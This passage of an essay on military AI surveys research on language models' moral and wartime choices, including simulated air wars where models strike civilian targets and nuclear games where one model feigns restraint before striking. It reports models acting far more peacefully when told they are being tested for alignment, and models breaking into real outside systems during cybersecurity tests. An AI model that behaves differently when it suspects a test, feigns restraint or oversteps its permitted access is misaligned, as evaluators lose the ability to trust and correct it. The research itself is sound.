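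Rules also have to be good. Procedure called for Petrov to pass the warning on, and he did well not to present it as real. If the rule had been to treat no warning as an attack until a different kind of sensor confirmed it, the result would have been the same without depending on his nerve. In Minab, a rule against striking a building on the basis of a seven-year-old image would probably have saved the school. Commanders did have warnings, but people in a hurry ignored them. Software could enforce such a rule by blocking a target until somebody supplied a recent image. People would die if this delayed an urgent strike, but the school's record had been wrong for years, and checking a fixed building usually takes much less time than that.

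The case for rules is weaker when forecasts look only a short time ahead and people have tested them many times. Whenever Iron Dome lets a rocket through, its operators can compare the predicted landing point with the actual one. If interceptors ran short, the operators would have good evidence of which rockets threatened the most people.

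## How current AI models decide about war and civilian deaths

Iron Dome applies a rule that its engineers wrote, so its operators know what it will do if its forecast is accurate. A language model contains no such rule, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its answers. In 2025 and 2026 they tried to do so using trolley problems, imaginary wars and nuclear crises, and found that the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

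### Trolleys, footbridges and the wording of the question

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step was much more likely than GPT-4o, which answers directly, to sacrifice one person to save five. They wondered whether smarter models would become more utilitarian. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested this idea on four OpenAI models, all now old, by giving them the same dilemmas in four wordings, 100 times each.

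The original prompt named the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes 14 per cent of the time. When Himmelreich described the scene instead of naming it, GPT-4o said yes every time, and when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99 per cent of the time. The first figure was low mainly because more than two-thirds of the replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, not because GPT-4o chose to protect the one person on the side track. With either of the new wordings, all four models chose to save the greater number at least 94 per cent of the time.

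GPT-4o never recommended pushing a stranger off the footbridge, however the prompt was worded. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, seldom recommended it when the prompt only named the dilemma, but did so 71 and 43 per cent of the time, respectively, when the prompt described it. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason step by step, never recommended pushing when given the full description, but called it permissible 92 per cent of the time when asked about permissibility. The models' answers therefore fit the common human view that turning the trolley is easier to justify than pushing somebody in front of it, but some models recommend or permit pushing when the question changes slightly.

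Himmelreich also found by accident that GPT-4o's answers changed over time. Its answer to the original trolley prompt was yes 30 per cent of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14 per cent nine days later, although the prompt and the model version were the same. He suspects that OpenAI had changed something around the model, such as a safety filter. If an army rented a model from a company, the model's recommendations could change in the same way without anyone having decided that they should.

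*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios with step-by-step reasoning off and then on. All five permitted pulling the lever in the standard trolley case. With reasoning off, they were unanimous on 79 scenarios and agreed on the other 21 about as often as they would have by chance. Low agreement on those 21 is expected, because Madur selected them for the models' disagreement.

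Switching reasoning on changed 1 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. The models agreed somewhat more on the 21 disputed scenarios, but agreement across all 100 hardly changed. Some of the apparent increase may come simply from asking again about scenarios chosen because the models had disagreed on them. Madur collected only three answers to each question in each mode and had no human answers for comparison.

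### Leaving things as they are

A bias towards inaction might worry a commander more. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with pairs of scenarios, including a pair about a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend is waiting to be told whether to put the deer down, and the model has to say whether to give the instruction. In the other, the friend will put it down unless somebody objects, and the model has to say whether to stop him. A model that answers no both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so its answers can't be based on a view about what is best for the deer.

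Across 218 such pairs, the share of double noes ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, a small model also made by Google. Within each model family, larger models showed less of this bias. Lee and colleagues had chosen these pairs because they were hard cases, on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. The average share of double noes was 30 per cent on these pairs and 17 per cent on a random sample of all their scenarios.

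Gemini 2.0 Flash was instead biased towards acting, saying yes both times in 23 per cent of pairs. Telling models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias towards inaction, but sometimes pushed them towards acting in both versions.

The same thing could happen with the rocket launcher. An officer who asks a biased model whether to order the strike would get the answer no. If headquarters had already scheduled the strike and the officer asked whether to cancel it, the answer would also be no. Whether the family next door lives would then depend on whether the strike was already scheduled.

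People have this bias too, but Lee and colleagues cite work by Cheung and others, who found in 2025 that it was stronger in language models. That comparison used only 13 pairs of scenarios and a few kinds of model.

### What happens when models discuss a dilemma

Armies may want several models to check one another's plans. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds, then compared their ratings with those of a copy working alone. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. After discussion, all six rated it more acceptable to harm one person directly, such as by pushing them, in order to save others, though the change for GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three. Discussion did not significantly change the ratings for harm caused indirectly,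 such as by flipping a switch.

Groups of people shift in the same direction. According to research cited by Keshmirian and colleagues, this is because people in groups pay more attention to consequences. The models seem to have made the shift in several ways. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so led to the best outcome. Groups of Llama 3.3 did too, but they also became more favourable to some choices with the worst outcome, which a utilitarian would oppose.

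On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models were more accepting of harming people as a means to a good end after discussion. The doctrine of double effect forbids such harm. A committee of models might therefore be a poor safeguard against a plan to bomb civilians into surrender, and could even be worse than one model alone. The experiment had no assigned dissenter, and including one might have changed the result.

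### Starting a war

Trolley problems specify how many people will die but leave out nearly everything else that leaders think about. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers to play a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to force another government to change a policy. Each prompt gave a high or low forecast for five factors: the chance of success, support at home, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. There were 32 possible combinations.

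Each model rated its willingness to start each war ten times, on a scale from 0 to 100. It then did so ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the beginning of the prompt. This produced 12,800 judgements.

Average willingness was 20.7 without the sentence and 7.3 with it. Willingness fell in all 20 models, by amounts ranging from about 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which fell almost to zero.

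Even at the higher average, the models were mostly reluctant. But nothing in the prompt suggests that the war would save any lives, so a machine that minimised total harm should have given a rating at or near zero every time. Instead, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. With the added sentence, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models and the chance of success for the other eight.

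Chupilkin shows that the sentence did little to make the models care more about civilians. With the sentence included, the ratings bunched together near zero, so every factor moved them by fewer points. He corrected for this by dividing each effect by the spread of the model's own ratings, separately with and without the sentence. If the sentence had halved every rating, for example, the corrected effects would have stayed the same.

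| Forecast changed from low to high | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian casualties | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Support at home | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military casualties | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

*Size of each effect in standard deviations, from Chupilkin. Success and support raised willingness, and the other three lowered it.*

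The effect of success fell by almost a third, and the effect of support at home fell by half. The effect of civilian casualties rose so little that the change could be due to chance. For most of the models whose main factor changed, civilian casualties became the main factor because the strategic reasons for fighting had lost influence. The sentence may have led many models to rule the war out, after which the chance of winning hardly affected their answers. The experiment can't test this because it records only the models' inputs and outputs.

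When the models were told about the test, military casualties also lost most of their effect on the models' decisions. A machine that minimised total harm would count soldiers' deaths too, so in this respect the models moved further from that standard.

The forecasts were only "high" or "low", so the results don't show how many civilian deaths any model would accept for a given chance of success. The added sentence was unusually blunt, and a subtler hint might have had less effect. Chupilkin chose the 20 models himself, and their developers can change them without notice.

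### Choosing targets as a crisis goes on

Chupilkin had models judge each war once, before it began, whereas *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) followed three older models through simulated air wars. Drinkall chose GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 because their developers had contracts with the US Department of Defense. In each simulation, six copies of one model ran six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomatic messages, cyber operations, and strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets and five dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

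He measured legal risk with two rates. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation, and any such strike appears to break the rule of distinction. The dual-use target rate is the same average for targets such as bridges and ports, which may be lawful to strike if the attacker has weighed the harm to civilians.

To measure how much harm a model accepted, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks on similar places in the past ten years. A bridge counts as 5 casualties, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. The average over all of a model's strikes on such targets is its mean simulated non-combatant casualty value. He modelled this value on the American casualty threshold, which officers set beforehand, but he inferred his from the model's choices. Another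 measure averages the most harmful strike in each simulation.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

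*Results from Drinkall.*

Llama 3.1 attacked civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini 2.5. GPT-4o fell between them, but there were too few simulations to clearly distinguish its number of civilian strikes from either model's. The number of these strikes varied little by region. Six countries taking three actions a turn could take 252 actions in a simulation, so even Llama rarely chose to attack civilian targets. But an officer who ordered three strikes on hospitals and refugee camps could hardly defend himself by saying that such orders were a small share of his decisions.

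Across the three models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 20.5 in the middle of the crisis and 27.7 in the last five turns. A few strikes with very high casualty values can produce an average this high. For example, nine strikes on power stations, at 10 casualties each, and one on a hospital average 30. Strikes on civilian targets also became more frequent later in the crisis. A test that stopped after a few turns would therefore have made all three models look more careful than they were.

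The casualty values are useful for comparing models, but they don't forecast deaths. They don't account for the time of day or any warning given, and Drinkall assigned no casualties to strikes on military targets, so their sum doesn't measure total harm. As he acknowledges, half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. He also had no human players, so the results don't show whether officers given the same list would have done better.

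### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and an accident rule occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

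In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the rung of the ladder where tactical nuclear use begins, or a higher one. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures probably overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because Payne counts every choice at or above that rung, and some of the higher rungs are only threats. All-out nuclear war was rare. Claude never chose it, Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser choice.

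Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other two models. In games with no fixed end, it usually held back, and it lost every time. In games with a known final turn, it always reached the tactical threshold and won three-quarters of the time. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, then launched a series of nuclear strikes on the 19th. It described the strikes as limited to military targets and avoiding population centres, but the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Gemini, by contrast, explicitly threatened to attack its opponent's cities. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline meant certain defeat, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

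The ladder had eight options for making concessions, from a minor compromise to surrender, but no model used any of them in more than 300 turns. A machine that minimised total harm would often have given up disputed territory to avoid a nuclear exchange. The models were playing to win, and Payne's scenarios rewarded winning. In some prompts, Payne told the models that their opportunity might not come again. The deadlines also came with different stories, so Payne can't completely separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story.

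Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) took almost the opposite approach in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asking many separate questions. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at the AI company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

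In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threatening nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, so neither "hawkish" nor "cautious" describes it well.

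The country a model was advising affected its choices more than added pressure did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real policy differences between states. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for only three models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

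The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness. An army could reduce the randomness, but a model's answers may be consistent and still wrong. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

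GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much the set-up matters. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, but reached Payne's tactical threshold in almost two-thirds of its games. Part of the difference arises because a game gives a model many chances to reach the threshold, but a 2 per cent chance on each of 16 turns, about the average length of a game, would produce only a 28 per cent chance over the whole game. Payne's threshold also includes some threats, and his models faced opponents who exploited restraint.

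Jensen and colleagues offered the models only fixed options, except in a small check where the models could reject them all. They did so in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, usually proposing a combination of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether a 20 per cent rate of nuclear threats is reckless or close to what a panel of generals would recommend.

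### From simulations to deployed systems

Simulations are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. Drinkall's results show that three widely used models would sometimes pick a civilian target from a list without being ordered to. That is a good reason not to let such a model choose targets unsupervised. But a model that never picked a hospital in 30 simulations could still pick one several per cent of the time, even in crises exactly like the simulated ones.

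Real crises will not exactly resemble these experiments, and an army would not use the models unmodified. It would give them its own instructions and data, and might add a filter that blocks attacks on protected buildings. This could make a system much safer than the models Drinkall tested. Other changes could make it more dangerous, since an instruction to win before a certain date resembles the deadlines that made GPT-5.2 so aggressive. The rates of civilian strikes and nuclear threats in the experiments therefore can't be assumed to hold for any deployed system, including one built on the same model.

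Models' ability to recognise tests is a harder problem to fix. Chupilkin's sentence announcing the purpose of the test made every model look more peaceful, though he points out that this doesn't prove any of them was deceiving anyone. But a procurement officer who included that sentence would have seen an average willingness of 7, while a commander who later asked the same question without it would have seen 21.

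A model may also mistake real events for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real.

It is also unclear how the models compare with the people they would advise or replace. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game about a conflict between the United States and China, in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed. Experts can be inconsistent too, but nobody has yet measured how inconsistent they are in the nuclear scenarios. Until somebody does, the models' inconsistency is a strong reason not to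 trust a single answer from them, but a weaker reason to think people would decide better.

The war experiments also don't measure the number that matters most for a sacrificial decision, which is how many lives an attack has to save before a model will accept 20 civilian deaths. Nor do they test whether that number changes when the civilians belong to the other side. In the trolley problems, lives are at stake whichever option the model chooses, but the deaths are certain, whereas a commander can only estimate them.

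## How people judge and trust machines that sacrifice some to save others

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked people to judge a military decision in a story taken from the film *Eye in the Sky*. During a secret operation to capture terrorists, the military discovers that they are planning a suicide bombing. Commanders approve a missile strike, but the blast might kill a child. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI without a body decides whether to go ahead.

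### The pilot, the drone and the AI

In the first of three experiments, 720 people each read one version, in which the decision-maker either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. They then said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated, from 0 to 100, how much blame it deserved.

Many participants did not accept that a machine could make a moral decision, and wrote comments such as "it's a machine" or "merely programmed". Malle and colleagues excluded these participants, who made up 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. Most had given the machine little or no blame, so Malle and colleagues argue that including them would have lowered its average blame without changing how blame for launching compared with blame for cancelling. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to study people who accept the premise, but a government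 that wants public support for such a drone cannot leave out half the public. It is also unclear what the excluded people would have thought of using the drone, since someone can refuse to blame a drone for the same reason they would refuse to blame a missile.

In the other two experiments, 549 and 556 people first said what the decision-maker should do. Support for launching was 83 per cent for the AI, 80 per cent for the drone and 83 per cent for the pilot, and the differences could easily be due to chance. In the farmhouse study by Danielson and colleagues, only 24 per cent supported the strike when the bystander was an innocent farmer. People can consistently support the first strike and reject the second, because in the first the child might survive and the terrorists were about to attack. But 80 per cent should not be taken as the public's general view of killing bystanders.

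Participants judged people and machines differently once they knew the decision. In the first experiment, 26 per cent thought the pilot was wrong to cancel the strike and 15 per cent thought he was wrong to launch it. For the two machines together, 20 per cent thought it was wrong to cancel and 28 per cent thought it was wrong to launch.

Blame showed a similar contrast. Participants generally blamed cancelling more than launching, whoever did it. With that general tendency removed, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. In the second experiment, which compared the pilot only with the AI, the gap was 9.6 points in each direction. These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but they appeared in both experiments.

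Malle and colleagues attribute the contrast to the chain of command. A pilot who launches is carrying out a decision his superiors approved, which partly excuses him if the child dies, whereas a pilot who cancels is going against them. People may see a machine as more independent, so its superiors' approval neither excuses it for launching nor makes it more blameworthy for cancelling.

The third experiment tested this account by giving some pilots full authority to decide. Participants blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed a pilot with full authority only 8.5 points more. The researchers also made the drone seem less independent by dropping the word "autonomous" after its first mention, and the contrast between drone and pilot was no longer significant. Both results fit the account but don't prove it, because the effect of giving the pilot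 authority fell just short of significance and the contrast between drone and pilot may still exist.

Judgements about civilian dilemmas provide some indirect support. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, note that people blame robots more than humans for failing to sacrifice one person to save several, and they found parallel judgements in the United States and Japan. In the military story, people blame the human more for holding back. One difference is that nobody has ordered a civilian bystander to act.

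Participants blamed the pilot most when he declined a permitted killing, which is awkward for anyone who, like Leveringhaus, values a soldier's freedom to do so. Commanders who fear criticism for cancelled strikes might find it easier to let a machine cancel them.

In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) explain such contrasts somewhat differently. People can imagine being the pilot, so they think of justifications for him, but they can't imagine being the machine. Malle and Scheutz conclude that machines will have to state their justifications if people are to understand and accept their decisions. Language models can already write fluent justifications, but these may have little to do with how the model reached its decision. People might accept a bad strike because the machine explained it well.

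### When people think about the programmers

Malle and colleagues say little in their story about who built the drone. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether mentioning the people behind a machine makes a difference. In August 2025 they surveyed 1,002 American adults about a version of the trolley problem set in a mine. A runaway train will kill the four miners on board unless somebody diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner.

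Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stood at the switch, and in the second, an advanced repair robot did. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth described the same robot but asked participants to judge the engineers for programming it to divert the train.

| Who the participants judged | Diverting is permissible | It should be done |
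|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

*Share of participants who agreed, from Chen and Xie.*

When the programmers were mentioned, the share of participants who thought the robot could permissibly divert the train fell by about nine percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants were also clearly less willing to say that engineers should program the sacrifice than that a robot should carry it out when no programmers were mentioned. The difference between the engineers and the repairman is less certain, since it was of borderline statistical significance on both questions. A majority approved of the sacrifice in every version.

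Chen and Xie suggest two reasons for the drop. The first is that engineers set a standing rule for every future case, while a repairman makes a single tragic choice. The second is that people may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all, and mentioning the programmers reminds them that someone chose to let it.

In their written explanations, 7.6 per cent of participants who judged the unexplained robot objected that robots should not make life-and-death decisions, as did 12.4 per cent when the programmers were mentioned and 5.6 per cent of those who judged the engineers. If people mainly objected to the engineers delegating the decision, they would probably have raised this more often when judging them. People who judged the engineers were more likely to object that diverting the train is active killing (12 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent for each version of the robot).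 A language model sorted these answers into themes, and Chen and Xie treat this part of the study as exploratory.

The finding is a problem for Omand's proposal, because a moral weight set in advance is a standing rule with a known author. If Chen and Xie's result carries over to war, the openness that makes somebody answerable for a sacrifice will also make the public less willing to accept it. The ministers who rejected the V-1 deception similarly worried about the public finding out.

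An army could try to avoid the problem by describing its system as autonomous and saying little about who configured it. That might well raise public approval, but only by hiding the fact that somebody chose the weights.

Eighty-nine of the 1,002 participants said that diverting the train was impermissible but should be done anyway. Some may have misread a question, but the position is a respectable one, and Walzer holds the same view of what leaders do in a supreme emergency. A machine that ranks its options by a single score can choose or reject the sacrifice, but the score cannot record that the chosen act was also wrong.

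The experiment was set in a mine, and all its participants were American. Chen and Xie did not say whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. This could matter because most current AI systems learn from data, and people might be more forgiving of engineers who never wrote a rule that one miner should die. By contrast, a commander would deliberately choose each of Omand's weights.

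### Distrust of utilitarian advisers

Most people in these experiments wanted the larger number saved. They might still not welcome a machine built to do that, because a person can approve of one such choice without trusting someone who always decides by counting lives.

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), Myers and Everett ran four experiments with 2,604 people and found that participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. This aversion was stronger when the advice was utilitarian, though participants also distrusted human advisers who gave such advice. They expected AI to make utilitarian decisions, and even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

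People would distrust a machine that minimised total harm both because it is an AI and because its advice is utilitarian. Distrust of utilitarians may be rational, because a friend who would sacrifice any one person to save two others would also sacrifice you. An adviser who has reasoned well about the terrorists and the child may also reach an appalling conclusion in the next case. As with standing rules, people may accept a particular sacrifice and still fear a policy of making such sacrifices. But the people whom the adviser would save have good reason to want its advice followed, and an experiment about trust does not measure how many people the adviser would save.

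People also distinguish between what an AI will do and what it should do. Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff (2025) asked people about allocating scarce resources, where a fair distribution may do less good overall. People were more likely to say that an AI should put fairness ahead of total welfare than to say that a human should. The public may therefore want an AI to be fair even while expecting it to maximise total welfare.

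An air-defence machine designed to minimise harm would protect the crowded districts every time it was short of interceptors. If Kneer and Viehoff's result applies to war, people would want the machine to give even more weight than a minister to the other districts' claim to protection. But their scenarios were about allocating resources in general, and people might care less about fairness if an unequal distribution would save hundreds of lives.

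People do not always hold machines to stricter rules than humans. According to Chen and Xie, Chu and Liu found in 2023 that when saving several people required using one victim as a means, more participants thought a robot should do it than thought a human should. People judge humans and machines much the same for switching a runaway train, perhaps because most approve of it anyway. The public therefore has no single attitude to machine sacrifice that engineers could program. Its attitude depends on whether the victim is a means or a side effect, whether something scarce has to be shared out, and whether the programmers are mentioned.

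### Opinion on military AI in nine countries

Surveys of military AI cover many more people, though they ask about weapons in general, not about trading lives. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three were non-lethal, such as recommending safe evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

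The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country, behind the uses that leave the decision to kill with a person. Its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Campaigners can fairly say that people dislike removing human control over lethal force, but the public in most of these countries did not reject it outright.

A favourable view of AI in general was the best predictor of support for its military uses. Respondents who expected AI to bring economic growth or help governments manage crises were much more likely to accept these uses. Hawkish views about military force were the second-best predictor. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together. It was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system, but a favourable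 view of AI was more than four times as strong a predictor of attitudes to that system.

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who see AI as risky to be less supportive, but found them slightly more supportive. Perhaps these people think their own army can't do without a dangerous technology, though a single survey can't test this.

The question about the autonomous system mentions enemy units on a battlefield but no civilians, so someone who finds the system appropriate has not agreed that it may kill civilians to destroy a launcher. The question also describes a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive one would probably have met stronger principled opposition.

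Support for autonomous weapons also changes when people learn about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues, which found that this information had a similar effect in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support did not differ significantly by whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which makes it less likely that earlier American studies found high approval only because they used terrorists as targets. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

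When people change their attitude to a machine after seeing evidence of its mistakes, they are partly judging its performance. Some people would therefore find a machine more acceptable if it performed better.

### Blame for a machine's war crime

Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon bombed surrendering soldiers. The philosopher John Danaher added that people will want to punish somebody anyway, and called this mismatch a retribution gap. Kneer and Christen tested this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2023) by turning Sparrow's example into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany.

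In the study's story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced man named Woods, and the rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants rated how wrong the bombing was, and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

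Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the general sent the AI or Woods. They held the AI less responsible than Woods, but its average responsibility rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and about at the middle in Japan. In all three countries, they held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent Woods. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that the average responsibility rating for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions.

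People therefore don't seem to leave the responsibility gap that Sparrow described. When a machine replaces the pilot, they shift some of his share of the blame to the general and much of the rest to the machine, though the general who sent the AI still received less blame than Woods did for dropping the bomb himself. The shift toward the general is good news for philosophers who want commanders to answer for their weapons. Blaming the machine worries Kneer and Christen, because a machine can't be punished and a reckless general or manufacturer could encourage the public to blame it.

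The willingness to blame a machine seems to conflict with the first experiment by Malle and colleagues, in which half of the people who read about the drone denied that it was a moral agent. The methods may explain much of the difference. Malle and colleagues asked people to explain their judgements in words, while Kneer and Christen asked for a number, and somebody who thinks the question makes little sense may still choose a four. Kneer and Christen tried to keep people from confusing blame with causing the deaths by asking about each separately, but they say the result needs further study. Their study also had only about 50 people per version in each country, and all the countries were rich democracies.

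A war crime is easy to condemn because the surrendering soldiers' deaths saved nobody. If a machine deliberately sacrificed some people to save others, the public might blame the machine less, or might blame the minister who set its weights more. Chen and Xie's results suggest that people would blame the minister more, although the study measured approval rather than blame.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

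Surveys can measure whether people trust a machine, but people can trust a dangerous machine or fear a reliable one. Whether a machine deserves trust depends on how accurate its forecasts are, what its objectives are, and whether it stays within its limits when unmonitored.

People treat intelligence as a sign of good character. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine studies with 3,895 people. In some of these, participants rated an AI, read that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent, and then rated it again. They now thought it more moral, although they had read nothing about a change in its values. They also thought it more dangerous.

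Many AI safety researchers reject the inference that a more intelligent system will make better moral judgments, because a system can be very good at reaching a goal without the goal being a good one. Stuart Armstrong asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models currently tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. People who credit the agreement to intelligence would not notice if a developer cut that training to save time.

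If an army announced that its system predicted attacks better than any general, citizens might conclude that the system also cared about the people living near its targets, even though the announcement is evidence only of its forecasting ability. The nine-country survey suggests a similar danger. If support for military AI follows people's general view of AI, people who find a chatbot useful could become more willing to accept autonomous weapons, even though the weapons are no safer.

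Distrust can be mistaken too. If a machine killed fewer innocent people than officers do, public aversion to it would lead to more innocent deaths. The aversion that Myers and Everett found even among people who agreed with an AI's decision would then be hard to defend. A government in that position could publish the machine's record and let outsiders test it, but it would be wrong to describe the machine as less utilitarian than it is.

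### What public opinion can settle

In a democracy, voters are entitled to forbid a weapon even if experts think it would save lives. A government also needs to know whether citizens and soldiers will still support its decisions once the deaths become public. Even a strict utilitarian has to care about this, because losing public trust during a war can lead to more deaths. Opinion research can also draw attention to moral considerations that theories overlook. Philosophers and engineers should take seriously the distinction between making a tragic choice and writing a rule for such choices, however many people draw it.

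But participants in an experiment accept the facts they are given. In the mine scenario, the train will certainly kill four people if nobody acts, and survey answers cannot show whether a real machine's forecast of 200 deaths was right. Agreement also does not make a sacrifice permissible. Even if 83 per cent of people want a missile launched, somebody still has to give the child's parents a better justification than that percentage.

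A majority's approval carries especially little authority when the majority doesn't share the danger. If the British government had held a vote on the V-1 deception in July 1944, the rest of the country might well have approved it. South Londoners would have lost the vote, but they would still have had an equal claim to protection. Foreign civilians near a target would have no vote at all. They are also largely missing from the research. Jungherr and colleagues note that none of the nine countries they surveyed was in an active conflict zone.

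## What the law of war and state policy allow

Foreign civilians have no vote on the attacks that endanger them, but the law protects them, mainly through Additional Protocol I of 1977. This treaty supplements the Geneva Conventions and has 174 parties, according to *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*. The United States and Israel never joined, but both accept that similar rules bind them as customary law, which comes from what states do and regard as obligatory. At a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), a speaker from the Israeli military, giving personal views, said that states disagree about the scope of the customary duty to take precautions. Neither the treaty nor custom requires an army to choose the course with the least total harm, and in some cases choosing that course would be a war crime.

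### Four articles of Additional Protocol I

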